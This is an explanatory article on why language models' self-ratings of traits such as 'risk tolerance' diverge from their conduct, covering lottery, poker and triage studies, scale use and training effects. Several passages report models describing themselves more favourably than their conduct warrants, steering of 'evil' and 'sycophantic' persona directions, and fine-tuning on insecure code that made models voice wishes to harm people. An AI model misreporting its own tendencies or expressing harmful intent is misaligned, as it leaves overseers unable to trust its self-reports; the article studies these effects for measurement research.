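# How language models differ in what they mean by trait words such as "risk tolerance"

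## Trait words, conduct and self-descriptions in language models

A trait word is a word or phrase for a lasting tendency, such as "cautious", "bold" or "risk tolerance". People have long used such words to describe one another, and now also use them to describe language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write trait words into the documents that guide a model's training, researchers give models personality questionnaires, and users ask a model how careful it is. Anyone who compares two models' answers assumes that the word means roughly the same thing in both. If it doesn't, the models may act alike but describe themselves differently.

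Suppose a researcher gives two models a hundred choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and Model A and Model B make the same choice in each case. When the researcher then asks them to rate their own risk tolerance from 0 to 100, Model A answers 67 and Model B answers 37. Both could be right about themselves despite their identical choices, because they may count different things towards the rating. Both could also be wrong, or they could agree about everything except how to use the scale.

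### What a trait word summarises

Here, conduct means what a model does in tasks and conversations, such as the hundred lottery choices, but excludes what it says about itself. A self-description is any statement a model makes about its own tendencies, in free text or as a number on a scale, such as the numbers 67 and 37.

A trait word covers many kinds of conduct without specifying which ones count. Someone who calls a colleague cautious has certain occasions in mind and expects similar behavior in future, but another speaker might be thinking of different occasions. Even among people, attitudes to risk in one domain need not carry over to another, as Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. For example, a person may gamble with money but not with health. For a language model, "risk tolerance" could refer to how it chooses between lotteries,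 whether it answers medical questions without a disclaimer, or whether it deletes files without asking first.

Economists use "risk tolerance" in a much narrower sense, which a test can measure. The test finds the chooser's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser finds as attractive as a given gamble. For example, a coin toss for 20 or nothing pays 10 on average. A chooser whose certainty equivalent for it is 8 is risk-averse, one whose certainty equivalent is 10 is risk-neutral, and one whose certainty equivalent is 12 is risk-seeking. Models learn from text that uses both this sense and the looser everyday one, and a question that just mentions "risk tolerance" does not make clear which one the answer should use.

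### How a model comes to describe itself

Developers build a model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, web pages and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some grasp of the people in it. During post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing the replies they want and discouraging the rest. Post-training relies heavily on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers also fine-tune models in experiments to give them a new habit and see what else changes.

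Marks and colleagues propose that a user of a finished chatbot is mostly dealing with the Assistant, a character whose traits post-training has selected and refined. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it makes sense of some odd self-descriptions. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. These phrases came from the kind of text the model had learned to continue, and plainly did not describe the model itself.

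A model produces a number on a risk scale in the same way, by computing which reply is probable at that point in the dialogue. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked models to rate their risk predispositions from 0 ("completely risk-averse") to 100 ("completely risk-seeking"). Pretraining text about how AI systems behave may make an answer of 67 probable, and so may post-training replies in which the Assistant sounded confident. Some internal trace of how the model actually chooses may also contribute. The model has no log of its past decisions to look up unless somebody puts one in the prompt.

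### Activations, trait directions and model judges

Some of the evidence on trait words comes from activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. At each layer, these numbers form a list that researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait direction is the average difference in activations between text that shows a trait and text that shows its opposite.

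Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built such directions for "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous". For "evil" they had a model write as a character who means harm and again as a harmless one. They threw out replies that were incoherent or failed to show the intended character, averaged the activations over the replies that remained in each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

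v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for the replies that show the trait, h̄⁻ the average for their opposites, and v the trait direction. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. If adding v makes the replies crueller, the direction causally affects cruelty, though it may affect other things too. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions from instructions to take or avoid risk in particular games. After they removed incidental features, mainly a tendency towards larger quantities, the directions kept only 32 per cent of their effect on play.

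Researchers with thousands of replies to score for a trait such as evil usually use a model judge, a language model that rates the conduct of another model or a person. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score each reply from 0 to 100 and checked its scores against human ones. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected ratings of the same 25 models' conduct from 151 people and three model judges. The two sets correlated at 0.51 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model judge applies its own interpretation of the trait word, so differences in what models mean by the word can also affect the scores.

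### Four causes of the gap

Model A's 67 and Model B's 37 could reflect a **difference in meaning**, where two models count different kinds of conduct as showing the same trait, or weight them differently. For example, Model A's number might mostly reflect its readiness to gamble, while Model B's mostly reflects its readiness to act without permission, which it seldom does. Both self-reports would then be accurate but describe different conduct.

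One way to look for such differences is to examine a word's operational semantics, meaning how a model's output changes when someone adds the word to the prompt. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) use the term this way in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*. They found that asking Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text made the output more dishonest 97 per cent of the time, which few people would expect. But a model could respond unusually to a trait word in a prompt and still apply the word to itself in the ordinary way, or the reverse.

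When two models have a **difference in scale use**, they mean the same thing by the trait word and rank conduct in the same order, but one gives systematically higher, lower or more extreme scores. In another invented example, both models rate the risk tolerance of a skydiver, a day trader and a man who reads every contract twice. Model A gives them 90, 70 and 40, and Model B gives them 60, 40 and 10. The models agree on who is bolder than whom and by how much, but Model B's scores are all 30 points lower, which is the same as the gap between 67 and 37.

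Models often have habits in how they use a rating scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared models with human survey respondents and found that 27 per cent of the human answers fell at the ends of the scale, against 2.4 per cent of those from GPT-5.4-mini. The eight models in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) differed, before any attempt to sway them, in how often their preferred answer was 1 or 7 on a seven-point scale. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a personality inventory to 56 models and traced 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between them to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the question. The corresponding share among people was 9 to 16 per cent. A model that leans towards the "agree" end tends to agree both that it worries about things and that it keeps its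 cool. Researchers therefore want measurement invariance before they compare questionnaire scores, meaning that an item relates to the trait in the same way in every group compared.

**Self-presentation** is a tendency, largely from training, to describe oneself in an approved way regardless of one's conduct. If Model B's developer rewarded replies in which the Assistant sounded prudent, Model B may answer 37 while gambling exactly as Model A does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured the effect by changing only the subject of a question. Models' estimates of how often they would behave in some harmful way were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for capable AI agents in general.

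Finally, a model may have **poor access to its own tendencies**. Model A's 67 and Model B's 37 might be different guesses at what AI systems are like, unrelated to how either model chooses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports mixed evidence on access. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's record, which suggests that the first model had information about itself beyond that record. In another, models' judgements about their own linguistic knowledge matched the probabilities they assign to sentences no better than they matched those of other models. Blandfort and Pawar lean towards the view that access is poor, because even with the exact test items in view, models' forecasts of their own conduct were no more accurate than their forecasts for AI agents in general.

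These causes can act together, and separating them takes more than a single pair of scores. If both models rate strangers as well as themselves, and Model B's ratings are thirty points lower for everyone, the models probably use the scale differently. If their ratings differ for gamblers but not for rule-breakers, they probably disagree about what the word covers.

### What "identical behaviour" can mean

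The invented case also assumes that Models A and B behave identically. In research on language models, "behave identically" can mean that the models give the same answers on a fixed set of tasks, were trained on the same examples, or were shown the same transcript.

Tests of choice under risk can show that models give **the same answers on a fixed set of tasks**. For example, Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between fifty-fifty gambles for play-money tokens, with an average payoff of ten, and a range of sure amounts. When the tokens were to go to the model itself, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B all had the same certainty equivalent, 9.50.

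When gambles were worth ten million dollars on average, Sonnet 5 would accept a sure sum about 24 per cent below the average payoff and GPT-5.6 Sol one about 8 per cent below, while Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at every stake. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 9.50 for their own tokens, but when choosing for a human, GLM-5.2 fell to 8.34 while GPT-5.6 Sol remained at 9.50. A scenario about a teachers' pension fund made GPT-5.6 Sol markedly more cautious than predicted by its answers to gambles stated only as numbers, but had no such effect on Sonnet 5.

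Two models with the same certainty equivalent can still behave differently within the test. One may switch from always gambling to always taking the sure amount in a single step, while another switches gradually over several. Their stated reasons can differ too. When Claude Opus 5 took the gamble with the higher average payoff, it often weighed reasons for restraint first, whereas Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to calculate the two averages and pick the larger. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that such written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives a choice. They also do not assume that answers about lotteries will predict what a model does when it acts with more autonomy. Steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will. Directions built from a model's own choices in one risk game strongly changed its play in that game but kept only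 7 per cent of their effect in another.

This means the self-descriptions, the 67 and the 37, may reflect a difference between the models outside the lotteries rather than a difference in how they use words or scales.

Fine-tuning experiments hold the training examples fixed. Bozoukov and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on risky economic choices and then asked about its attitude to risk. Its answers matched the trained behaviour every time, whether the training had adjusted a small part of one layer or parts of every layer. This design can show that a change in conduct brings a change in self-description, but two models trained on the same examples may still behave differently, because their pretraining differs and they may generalise differently. Small changes in context matter even within one model. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training on insecure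 computer code made models express a wish to harm people. This broader misbehaviour did not appear when the training code was the same but the user explicitly asked for it to be insecure.

Rating studies come closest to holding conduct constant, because they show several models the same material and ask each to score it. The material may be a transcript of a real conversation or a vignette, which is a short, fixed description of someone's conduct. Because the conduct is a third party's, the scores don't depend on how well a model knows its own tendencies, and self-presentation affects them much less. Differences between the models' scores therefore mostly reflect what each model means by the trait word and how it uses the scale. However, a model may apply a word differently to itself than to others.

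Many other studies hold the questions, prompts or steering constant rather than the models' conduct. Meyer and colleagues gave every model the same questionnaire items. Contreras gave 25 models the same twenty prompts in order to compare the variation in their replies with their self-descriptions. Jones and colleagues fixed the word in the prompt, and Kocielnik and colleagues fixed the method and strength of steering while a model either filled in a questionnaire or played a game. No study yet appears to have matched the conduct of different models exactly and then compared what each means by a trait word.

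## Why the same choices fit several meanings of risk tolerance

A model's choices don't show what it counts as risk, or which kinds of conduct it would include under "risk tolerance". Two models could therefore match on every choice in a test and still use the phrase differently.

### What the phrase can refer to

Economists often use "risk tolerance" for the curvature of a utility function, which assigns each amount of money a value to the chooser. If a second $50 adds less value than the first, the curve flattens as it rises, and the chooser will accept a certain sum smaller than a gamble's average payoff instead of gambling. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, point out that in this tradition risk attitude is only a label for the shape of the curve, although many people take it for a personality trait. The shape also combines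 a person's dislike of uncertainty with how much they value extra money, which Mikaelson and colleagues separate. A woman who prefers a small certain sum to a slim chance of a fortune may dislike uncertainty, or she may have no use for a fortune.

Risk tolerance can also mean accepting variance, the spread of possible payoffs around their average, or accepting the possibility of loss or harm. Economists usually define risk as variance in money outcomes, while psychologists and clinicians usually mean behaviour that could do damage (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*). Two options can be equally risky by the first definition but not by the second. Suppose a ticket has a 10 per cent chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing, while a bet has a 90 per cent chance of winning $20 and a 10 per cent chance of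 losing $80. Both pay $10 on average and have the same variance, but only the bet can leave the player worse off. Someone who cares only about variance has no reason to prefer either, but someone who fears losses will want the ticket.

People also take risks that they don't notice. Blais and Weber therefore distinguish how much risk a person takes from how risky the person thinks the activity is. Their term "perceived-risk attitude" means how strongly a given amount of perceived danger puts the person off. A driver who speeds because she believes the road is empty and one who speeds because he enjoys danger have the same record, but only the second is risk-tolerant in this sense.

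"Risk tolerance" may also refer to a single domain. A bank that asks about a customer's risk tolerance is asking about investments, while a surgeon who asks a patient about it is asking about operations. A language model's training text includes many conversations of both kinds, along with others about cheating, skydiving and deploying untested code.

### One lottery and the rules that fit it

Suppose a model can have $40 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $100, and it takes the gamble. A common way to describe such a choice is the utility function

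u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where x is the payoff and r measures risk aversion. At r = 0 the function is a straight line and the chooser is risk-neutral. A positive r bends the line towards caution, and a negative r describes someone who seeks risk. As long as r is below 1, a payoff of nothing has a utility of zero, so the model prefers the gamble when

0.5 × 100^(1−r) > 40^(1−r)

This simplifies to 2.5^(1−r) > 2, which holds when 1−r > ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76, so r must be below about 0.24. The choice therefore rules out little besides strong risk aversion. Risk-seeking and risk-neutral models both take the gamble, as does a mildly risk-averse model with r = 0.2, for which the gamble is worth about $42.

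The figure of 0.24 depends on what the model treats as x. If it treats the prize as an addition to $1,000 that it already holds, the same choice shows only that r is below about 8.6. The figure also depends on the model using the stated odds. At those odds, the gamble is worth only $25 to a model with r = 0.5, but the model would still take it if it assigned a chance of winning above 63 per cent.

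Some rules that fit the choice don't involve an attitude to risk. For example, a model might take the option with the larger number in it. This is a realistic concern because a bias towards larger quantities explained much of the apparent risk-taking in the steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues. The table compares four rules on three further choices. A model following any of the four would take the original gamble.

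| Rule | $40, or 50% chance of $100 | $45, or 50% chance of $100 | $60, or 50% chance of $100 | $40, or even odds of winning $120 and losing $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the higher average payoff | Gamble | Gamble | Sure sum | Gamble |
| Utility function with r = 0.2 | Gamble | Sure sum | Sure sum | No answer: the formula does not cover losses |
| Take the larger number | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
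| Never risk a loss, otherwise take the higher average | Gamble | Gamble | Sure sum | Sure sum |

More choices therefore help if the researcher picks them to separate particular rules, but they seldom leave just one rule that fits. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models either a sure amount, in whole tokens, or a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. A model that gambles against 9 tokens and takes a sure 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. Several models scored exactly that, but by the formula above, such a model could have any r from 0 to about 0.13. And if the test contains only money or tokens, extra choices can't show whether the model would count a reckless medical answer as evidence of risk tolerance.

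### Three models and two records of conduct

An invented example shows how the 67 and 37 from the opening case could arise. Suppose researchers score behavior in three domains from 0 to 1, by how often an agent takes the risky option. Models A, B and C all have profile 1, which means they take many financial risks (0.8), few health risks (0.2) and hardly any ethical ones (0.1). Each model knows its own record perfectly and reports it honestly.

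Model A uses "risk tolerance" mainly for money, giving financial conduct a weight of 0.8 and the other two domains 0.1 each. Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.67, which it reports as 67. Model B weights the three domains equally and reports 37. Model C uses the same weights as Model A but scores everything 25 points lower, so it reports 42.

So far, B and C look like the same kind of model, since both give themselves scores far below A's. The researchers then ask all three models to rate another agent. This agent has profile 2, so it is careful with money (0.2) but takes many health risks (0.8) and a fair number of ethical ones (0.5).

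| | Financial | Health | Ethical | Model A's rating | Model B's rating | Model C's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67 | 37 | 42 |
| Profile 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29 | 50 | 4 |

Model C is again 25 points below Model A, as we would expect if the two only used the scale differently. Model B is now 21 points above A and rates profile 2 as the more risk-tolerant of the two, which A and C do not. Shifting or stretching A's scale cannot reverse the order of two profiles, so B must mean something different by "risk tolerance".

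Two profiles won't always be enough. Suppose a fourth model, D, weights the domains 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It rates the profiles 48 and 44, in the same order as A but closer together. A model with A's weights that bunches its ratings around the middle of the scale could give the same pair. To tell these two models apart, the researchers could add a third profile that scores 0.5 on financial risk and 0.9 on both of the other domains. Model D would rate it 70, and the other model would rate it about 47. A rater of this simple kind has four unknowns: two free weights (the third follows, because they add up to 1), a shift and a stretch. Four well-chosen profiles would be enough to determine them if the ratings contained no noise, but real ratings would require more.

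Two models that make the same choices between lotteries will have the same financial risk score, but their scores in other domains can differ. Suppose both score 0.8 for financial risk, weight all three domains equally and use the scale in the same way. A model that scores 0.2 and 0.1 in the other two domains will report a risk tolerance of 37, while one that scores 0.6 in both will report 67. The 30-point gap comes entirely from behavior that the lotteries did not test.

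### How risk-taking hangs together in people

Whether the domains need separate scores is partly an empirical question. If people who took risks with money also took risks with their health and honesty, any sensible weighting of the domains would rank people similarly, and it would hardly matter which weighting a speaker had in mind.

Blais and Weber tested this with 359 adults, 172 answering in English and 187 in French. Participants rated how likely they were to do each of 30 things, such as putting a tenth of their income into a new business, having unprotected sex, or disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue. They also rated how risky each one seemed. Differences between domains within the same person made up 87 per cent of the variation in reported risk-taking, and differences between people's averages made up 13 per cent. Part of the 87 per cent comes from differences between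 domains that nearly everyone shares. On subscales running from 6 to 42, participants averaged 32.6 for social risks and 16.9 for ethical ones. But people's rankings relative to one another also changed from one domain to the next. In the English version, the correlations between domain scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.60.

When Blais and Weber accounted for how risky each domain seemed to each person, this variation within people fell by 59 per cent. That fits their view that people react to danger fairly consistently but differ in where they see it. The evidence is only correlational, and the same people gave both ratings, which may have inflated the link.

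Even the five domains may be too coarse. *DOSPERT+M* surveyed 344 Americans and added questions about medical risks. The answers correlated poorly with the existing health and safety scale, so someone who rides without a seatbelt may still be nervous about surgery.

Frey and colleagues compared methods of measurement as well as domains. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day-long battery of 39 measures: 22 self-descriptions, 9 measures from tasks such as choosing lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon before it bursts, and 8 counts of real activities such as smoking and gambling. The average correlation between the self-descriptions and the tasks was only 0.06. It was only 0.08 among the tasks themselves, compared with 0.20 among the self-descriptions and 0.13 between the self-descriptions and the counts of real activities.

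Noisy measurement can lower correlations, and the tasks were noisy. When 109 participants came back after six months, their task scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.46, compared with 0.68 for self-descriptions. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025), which covers 358 measures, also found tasks less stable than self-reports. But the gap between tasks and self-descriptions remained when Frey and colleagues corrected for noise. The two kinds of measure also relate differently to cognitive abilities. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and number skills described themselves as slightly more risk-tolerant, but found no such link on average in tasks.

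Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single score that captures what many measures have in common. It was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, and it accounted for 61 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explained. Narrower factors such as health, investment and recreation accounted for the other 39 per cent. However, the whole model explained only 31 per cent of the variation in the measures, and the general factor was almost unrelated to the tasks. So people do seem to have something like an overall risk tolerance, but a lottery is a poor measure of it.

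One explanation Frey and colleagues offer is that people answer questions about themselves by recalling typical episodes from their lives, while each task prompts its own strategy. A language model normally has no such episodes to recall, so the general factor in people doesn't guarantee that models have one.

### Whether models' choices hold across lotteries

Researchers have mostly tested models on lotteries, where the answers depend heavily on how a model was trained to solve problems. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices built from three pairs of gambles, and varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They also compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on a list of past results, such as fifteen payouts of $100 and five of nothing.

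The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like an ideal chooser who always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 or more. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5 with the ideal chooser. The conversational models' choices shifted when the options changed places, when losses replaced gains, and especially when the models were shown past results instead of stated odds. Neither group chose much like the human participants. Based on comparisons between versions of the same open model, training in mathematical reasoning appears to cause most of the difference between the groups.

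A conversational model of this sort has no single risk tolerance for a lottery to measure, since swapping the two options may change its answer. A reasoning model answers consistently, but its answer may come from arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues make this argument about the newest models, four of which they tested on the 20-token coin toss in dozens of different wordings. Reversing the order of the options did not change the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but it changed Claude Opus 5's by 0.95 tokens. Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time changed its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens.

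OpenAI's newer full-size models have higher certainty equivalents. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because the models increasingly compute the two averages and pick the larger, not because they are growing bolder. Older models could usually do this calculation too, but more often chose according to the story around the gamble instead. Two model judges read the replies that chose the higher average and found that 35 per cent of GPT-4o's never engaged with the story, compared with 93 per cent of GPT-5.6's. If this account is right, a certainty equivalent near 9.5 mainly shows how a model solves this type of problem, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave where there is nothing to calculate or of what it takes "risk tolerance" to mean.

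Models with similar overall scores can choose in different ways. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested six smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all six scored as "average" on a questionnaire for investors. The study then looked for the utility function that best predicted each model's choices between randomly generated lotteries. The function with the parameter r, used above, was the best fit for two Qwen models. A more complicated formula, which doesn't value each payoff separately, was a better fit for three others. The best function's accuracy on new choices ranged from 94 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 60 per cent for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which is not far above guessing. Any value of r for a model like that would summarise a rule the model doesn't follow.

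An older result seems to give more support to a single trait, but it tested only choices about money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and then how much of $10 they would put into an asset with even odds of doubling or losing the money. Models that answered "risk-loving" invested more, including when the stakes were 10 or 50 times higher. Models would show this pattern whether they used "risk-loving" only for investments or for every kind of risk.

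### Whether they hold outside lotteries

To test how a story affects a model's choices between gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues first measured how each model responded to gambles described only by numbers, with various averages and spreads. They then compared this baseline with the model's choices in eight token games and thirteen realistic scenarios about matters such as medicine, farming and an AI system's computing power. Of these 21 settings, only the pension scenario changed the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and none significantly changed those of Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 stayed close to its baseline in all eight token games but became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios.

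Opus 5 shifted most in scenarios about its own standing. In one, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the 14. Treated as a lottery, this choice implies an r above 3, whereas its choices about its own tokens imply an r of about 0.12. The reply suggests a simpler explanation, because Opus 5 wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. Calculating r from this choice assumes that the model wants more autonomy. If it doesn't, the choice reveals little about its attitude to uncertainty, and a researcher who recorded it as extreme risk aversion would have mistaken a lack of interest in autonomy for a dislike of risk.

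In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate perceived danger from the response to it. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through unseen wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among three assets. In each task they both rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose an action. Sun and colleagues sorted the actions into five levels, from cautious to aggressive, and calculated each model's average aggressiveness across the whole range of perceived danger.

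The six models ranked in the same order in the medical and financial tasks, but their order in the drone task was quite different (rank correlation 0.33). Grok 4 caused the mismatch, as it was the most aggressive drone pilot but the most cautious with patients and money. The other five models kept the same order in all three tasks. This is the best evidence so far that some models have a general attitude to risk, but it comes from five models and excludes the one that didn't fit the pattern.

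The measures have weaknesses too. In the drone task, a model counted as cautious if it often corrected its course instead of pressing forward, but frequent corrections may partly reflect how well it detected the wind. Models may also use the danger rating scale differently. If one model rates a danger 60 and another rates the same level of danger 40, the gap will look like a difference in attitude.

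Poker is further from textbook lotteries, because models have to judge the odds themselves and respond to opponents. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em, in 30 sessions of 100 hands each. When every player was a copy of the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose to put money into roughly 18 to 23 per cent of hands, and GPT-5.4 into about 45 per cent. The models mostly kept these styles when all six played one another, although GPT-5.4 became even bolder and Gemini more cautious.

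The models responded to higher stakes in different ways that a single score would hide. Rong and colleagues raised the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the cost of playing, from 10 to 200 chips while every player still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered far fewer hands, GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising before the shared cards appeared, and Gemini barely changed. A rater who takes risk tolerance to mean willingness to enter a hand would notice the change in Claude most, while one who takes it to mean willingness to raise would pay more attention to GPT-5.4. Either rater could also mistake skill for caution, since a player that folds often may have correctly judged its cards to be poor.

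The lottery, triage and poker studies mostly used different versions of the models, so it is hard to compare one model's behavior across tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was in both the poker and lottery studies, though possibly in different versions. It was among the most cautious players in poker but almost exactly risk-neutral in the token lotteries.

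## How training gives models different readings of a trait word

No study has yet traced a trait word through the training of two models to show where their readings of it diverged. Researchers have instead changed one part of training at a time or compared finished models, and they have mostly measured values, behavior or questionnaire scores. Their results are still relevant to four possible sources of a model's reading of "cautious": how the word is used in pretraining text, the examples and ratings used in post-training, the developer's written description of the character it wants the model to have, and the default persona that serves as the baseline for "more" and "less" cautious.

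### Contexts in pretraining text

The mix of financial, medical and other uses of "risk tolerance" in pretraining text may vary between models. A model trained on more medical text may give health more weight when it applies the phrase. But large developers all draw heavily on the public web, so most of the contexts should overlap. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment appears to have tested it by varying the contexts of an ordinary trait word and then checking what the model counted as an instance of the trait.

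Training can give a word a meaning it didn't have before. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned an invented word during training. Without the word, the model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in a multiple-choice personality test. When the researchers put the word in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), all three scores rose to near the top of the scale, while conscientiousness and agreeableness fell. Because the word was invented, its association with these traits must have come from training. A word like "bold" already has an established meaning from long use, which may be much harder to change.

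Trait directions form early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built them from 17 versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. They found usable directions after 0.22 per cent of the training. Directions may form even earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherently. The timing varied by trait. The direction for "evil" reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the one for "humorous" barely worked even at the end.

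The directions also kept changing. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o label the kinds of evil in the text behind each direction, such as harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common during training in both OLMo-3 and Apertus, a multilingual model with different training data. In OLMo-3, "sycophantic" text also became less likely to sidestep a user's problematic view, but Apertus showed no such decline. The two models therefore ended up with broadly similar versions of both traits, but sycophancy developed differently in at least one way. The prompts partly determined which kinds of evil and sycophancy could appear, and the comparison can't show which feature of the training text caused the difference.

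The best-controlled evidence that pretraining has lasting effects comes from a study of values, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten reward models, which score replies and so influence what post-training reinforces. Each was built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same human preferences, yet the first still gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the second to variants of "Freedom".

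The pretrained models' word probabilities showed the same leaning before any post-training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with the same data and settings, the difference appeared again, and it persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data. So pretraining can cause a difference in values that later training doesn't remove. The experiments don't show that the models differ in what they mean by a word, because two models may agree about which conduct is bold and disagree about how good boldness is. A reward model that favours freedom might still reward bolder replies as "helpful", and so change what the model trained with it learns to call helpful, but nobody has tested this.

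In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) varied the training text directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on eleven different mixes, such as legal documents, or novels combined with Wikipedia. They then gave each version a Big Five questionnaire of about a thousand items, scored from 1 to 5. Conscientiousness ranged from 2.93 for the mix of novels and Wikipedia to 3.46 for biomedical papers and Wikipedia, compared with 3.25 for the original model. Extraversion fell in all eleven versions, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16.

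These shifts are modest, and much of what the questionnaire recorded may be noise. A model that picked answers at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41 across items. The original model's averages ran from 3.07 to 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. Wang and colleagues also propose linguistic causes, including a link between commands in the text and extraversion. But the mathematical mix, which had by far the most commands, produced an extraversion score of 2.99, well below the original model's. The experiment is evidence that different text can change questionnaire scores in one small model, but it doesn't show whether the text changed the model's reading of the items, its tendencies or its use of the scale.

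### Examples and ratings in post-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions taken from early pretraining still steered the finished OLMo-3 chat model. Post-training suppressed "evil" and "sycophantic" mostly at one stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Post-training seems to have changed how readily the model expressed these traits more than it changed the underlying directions.

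Other tendencies arise mainly in post-training. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found in several model families that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks was small or near zero in pretrained models and emerged during post-training. Training on a narrow set of examples could also change this preference. Pretraining text therefore doesn't explain every difference between two models, though a preference for harmless tasks is again not the same as an interpretation of the word "harmless".

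Post-training could change what a model means by a trait word through the labels on its training examples. "Helpful" is the clearest case, since two developers could both say they trained for helpfulness and have taught quite different things. In SHP, a widely used dataset, a forum comment counts as preferred if it outscored another comment on the same post despite appearing later. In HelpSteer3, annotators compared replies from AI assistants under explicit guidelines. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) trained several model families on each dataset. A model judge's quality scores rose steadily with more HelpSteer3 data, while training on SHP lowered every family's score below where it started. Filtering SHP by topic and score did not close the gap, which suggests that the preferences themselves were the problem, although the forum style of the comments may have contributed.

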